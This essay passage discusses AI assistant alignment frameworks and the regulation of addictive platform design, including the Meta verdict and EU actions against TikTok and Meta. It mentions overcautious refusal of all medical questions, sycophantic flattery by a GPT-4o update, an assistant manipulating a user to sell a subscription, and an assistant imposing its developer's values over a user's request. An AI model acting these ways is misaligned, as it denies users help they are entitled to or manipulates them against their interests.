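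Published rules are also weak evidence of how models behave. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, two months before the company released the GPT-4o update that heavily flattered people. But the rules give outsiders a standard to hold a company to.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report by Iason Gabriel, Arianna Manzini and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, describes alignment as a balance among four parties: the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it unduly favours one of them at another's expense. An assistant that kept a man talking past midnight to sell him a subscription would favour the developer over the user, and one that helped him harass his neighbour would favour the user over other people. This explains why an assistant should neither obey its user in everything nor treat the developer's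 wishes as final. But this balance doesn't settle how much the man's wish to stay up should count against his need for sleep, since both are his.

### Modelling values instead of preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) argues that rules written in ordinary language are too loose to govern how an AI assistant responds to people's wants. It gives the example of a student who asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. An instruction to be helpful is consistent with supplying the answers so that she passes, refusing so that she learns, or explaining the ideas without answering the questions. If the developer adds another rule after something goes wrong, nobody can predict how it will interact with the others. For example, an instruction to be safe might lead the assistant to refuse every medical question.

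Edelman and colleagues are just as critical of preferences. A ranking doesn't record why someone holds it, so putting a career before relationships looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. More information is lost inside a company, where a user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement figure in the recommender, then a number of daily users, then quarterly revenue. They conclude that aligning an AI system with its operator isn't enough, because the operator may be pursuing the wrong thing.

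One proposal, "thick models of value", restricts what can count as a value. One restriction would admit only considerations that are part of living well. Getting rich wouldn't count, because people want money for the sake of other things. Another would test whether a new value improves on an old one from the person's own point of view. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact may come to see that respect for the other person explains when each matters more. A system that used this test could distinguish a change that corrects an error in someone's values from one that just makes the person easier to please.

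In an early application, Klingefjord and colleagues asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A language model interviewed participants about what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply, such as whether it was kind or supportive. Only asking them to state their values might have produced slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice".

Edelman and colleagues say that their approach imposes no single vision of flourishing, and compare it to a grammar, which constrains how people speak without dictating what they say. I think the comparison is only partly right. A system that separates values from addictions and passing fads may have to decide whether Rawls's mathematician is right to count blades of grass, a kind of judgment that grammar doesn't require. The system will help her count grass if it accepts her aim as a value, but if it rejects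 her aim, the people who designed its test for values have overruled her.

They make a similar criticism of economists who try to correct preferences for error, since someone has to decide what counts as full information. A thick model lets people see and dispute such judgements, but someone still has to make them. Edelman and colleagues also acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical, with few implementations, so there is hardly any evidence that it would leave users better off.

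### A verdict against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided K.G.M. v. Meta, brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and by YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. In June, the judge refused to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. The verdict isn't final, because Meta appealed in July and YouTube soon did the same (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

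American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The woman's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the feed never ends. Design is hard to separate from content, since infinite scroll would have little appeal if every post were dull. During the trial, the companies often objected that the questions were straying into content.

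Here the jury decides, but only after the harm and at the request of the person who suffered it, so compensating her isn't paternalism. If the companies respond by changing their apps for everyone, other users have no such say.

Meta says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". The jury had to decide only whether negligence was a substantial factor in harming one person, so its verdict can't show how common such harm is. But a trial can examine severe harm to an individual that doesn't show up in averages.

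Six million dollars is unlikely to change how a company of Meta's size designs its products, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If a thousand plaintiffs won as much, the total would be $6 billion. In a case that New Mexico prosecutors brought over harm to children, a jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta, which has said it will appeal. But in a separate case, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

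### European action on addictive design

A regulator can act before anyone sues. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks that their services create and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, as Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached these duties through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It wants TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender.

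The Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Meta in July, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce real breaks, and make its recommender "less engagement-oriented". *Press-Release Governance* also calls the decision's legal basis contestable and says the decision is better understood as a strategic and symbolic step.

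On 6 November the Commission went further and challenged how TikTok's "For You" feed chooses videos. The more someone interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which the Commission thinks can be harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first direct EU challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender.

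All of these findings are still preliminary. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026) and the November ones "fundamentally inaccurate" (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of the worldwide turnover of its parent company, ByteDance. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion in sales that it reportedly hoped for, at most, in 2025.

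The Commission would decide here, but how far users could overrule it depends on the remedy. If autoplay is off by default, an adult who likes it can turn it back on, but users can't restore infinite scroll if a platform removes it altogether. If the remedy is a less engagement-oriented recommender, users can restore the old ranking only if the platform keeps it as an option.

It isn't yet clear whether these changes would work. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data, scientific research and interviews with experts, which provide evidence of a risk but don't test the remedies. Some of its indicators are also ambiguous. A teenager who opens an app forty times a day may be using it compulsively or arranging to meet friends. Regulators could ask a platform to turn off autoplay for a random half of its users and find out months later how they had slept and whether they wanted autoplay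 back.

### Whose values, and whose revenue

The strongest reason to distrust developers as supervisors is that they profit from the wants they would supervise. A company that charges for each message earns more from long conversations. One that charges a flat monthly fee saves money when conversations are short, but needs customers to want to renew. Neither pricing model rewards the company for telling customers something useful that leads them to cancel.

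A developer can also impose its values sincerely. Suppose its staff believe achievement matters more than ease, and train their assistant to steer people towards doing things for themselves. The woman who only wanted a story for her daughter would get writing exercises. She could insist on the story or switch to a competitor, but only if she realised what the assistant was doing. With hundreds of millions of users, such an assistant would influence far more people than any parent or teacher could.

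Mill's warning about ill-informed interference applies to regulators, even though they don't earn money from longer sessions. They also answer to voters and governments that may dislike particular content for reasons other than its effect on users. A rule about which videos are too sad gives regulators much more opportunity to act on such dislikes than a rule about autoplay does. It could also restrict videos about sadness that some people find comforting.

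Children are an easier case, since even Mill's principle doesn't cover them. Parents are the obvious people to supervise a child's wants, but the Commission points out that parental controls take time and skill to set up. Protective defaults help children whose parents never set up those controls.

The argument is weaker for adults. The Commission is also concerned about "vulnerable adults", but a platform can't easily identify them without collecting sensitive information about everyone. A design change that protects them also affects other adults, including the many who don't want to change how much they use their phones. Those adults could quickly switch off a default, but a ban would take away something they use and are content with.

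### Whether a platform can leave wants alone

Even if developers and regulators stand back and let people have what they want, designers still have to decide what a feed shows first and what happens, if anything, when a video ends. Autoplay and a pause are both design decisions. In Shirali's music app, most listeners' tastes and the app's aim of more listening determine what the man hears until he refuses. An engineer who leaves that aim in place is still choosing which of his wants the app will serve.

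This reply defeats the claim that an engagement-ranked feed is neutral. It also weakens an objection to protective defaults, since a user who never opens the settings gets a default that someone else chose regardless. Sugden's case for keeping people's options open doesn't favour autoplay over a pause, as long as the user can choose either.

But the reply that every app has some design doesn't show that every restriction is as acceptable as a default. Stopping after each video and asking whether he wants another leaves him free to say yes. If he then searches for the next episode and the app won't play it until morning, the app has interfered with his choice. If he had asked for that rule at lunchtime, he would have little to complain about. But a company or regulator that imposed it would need to show that the harm was serious enough to justify overriding an adult who knew what he was choosing.
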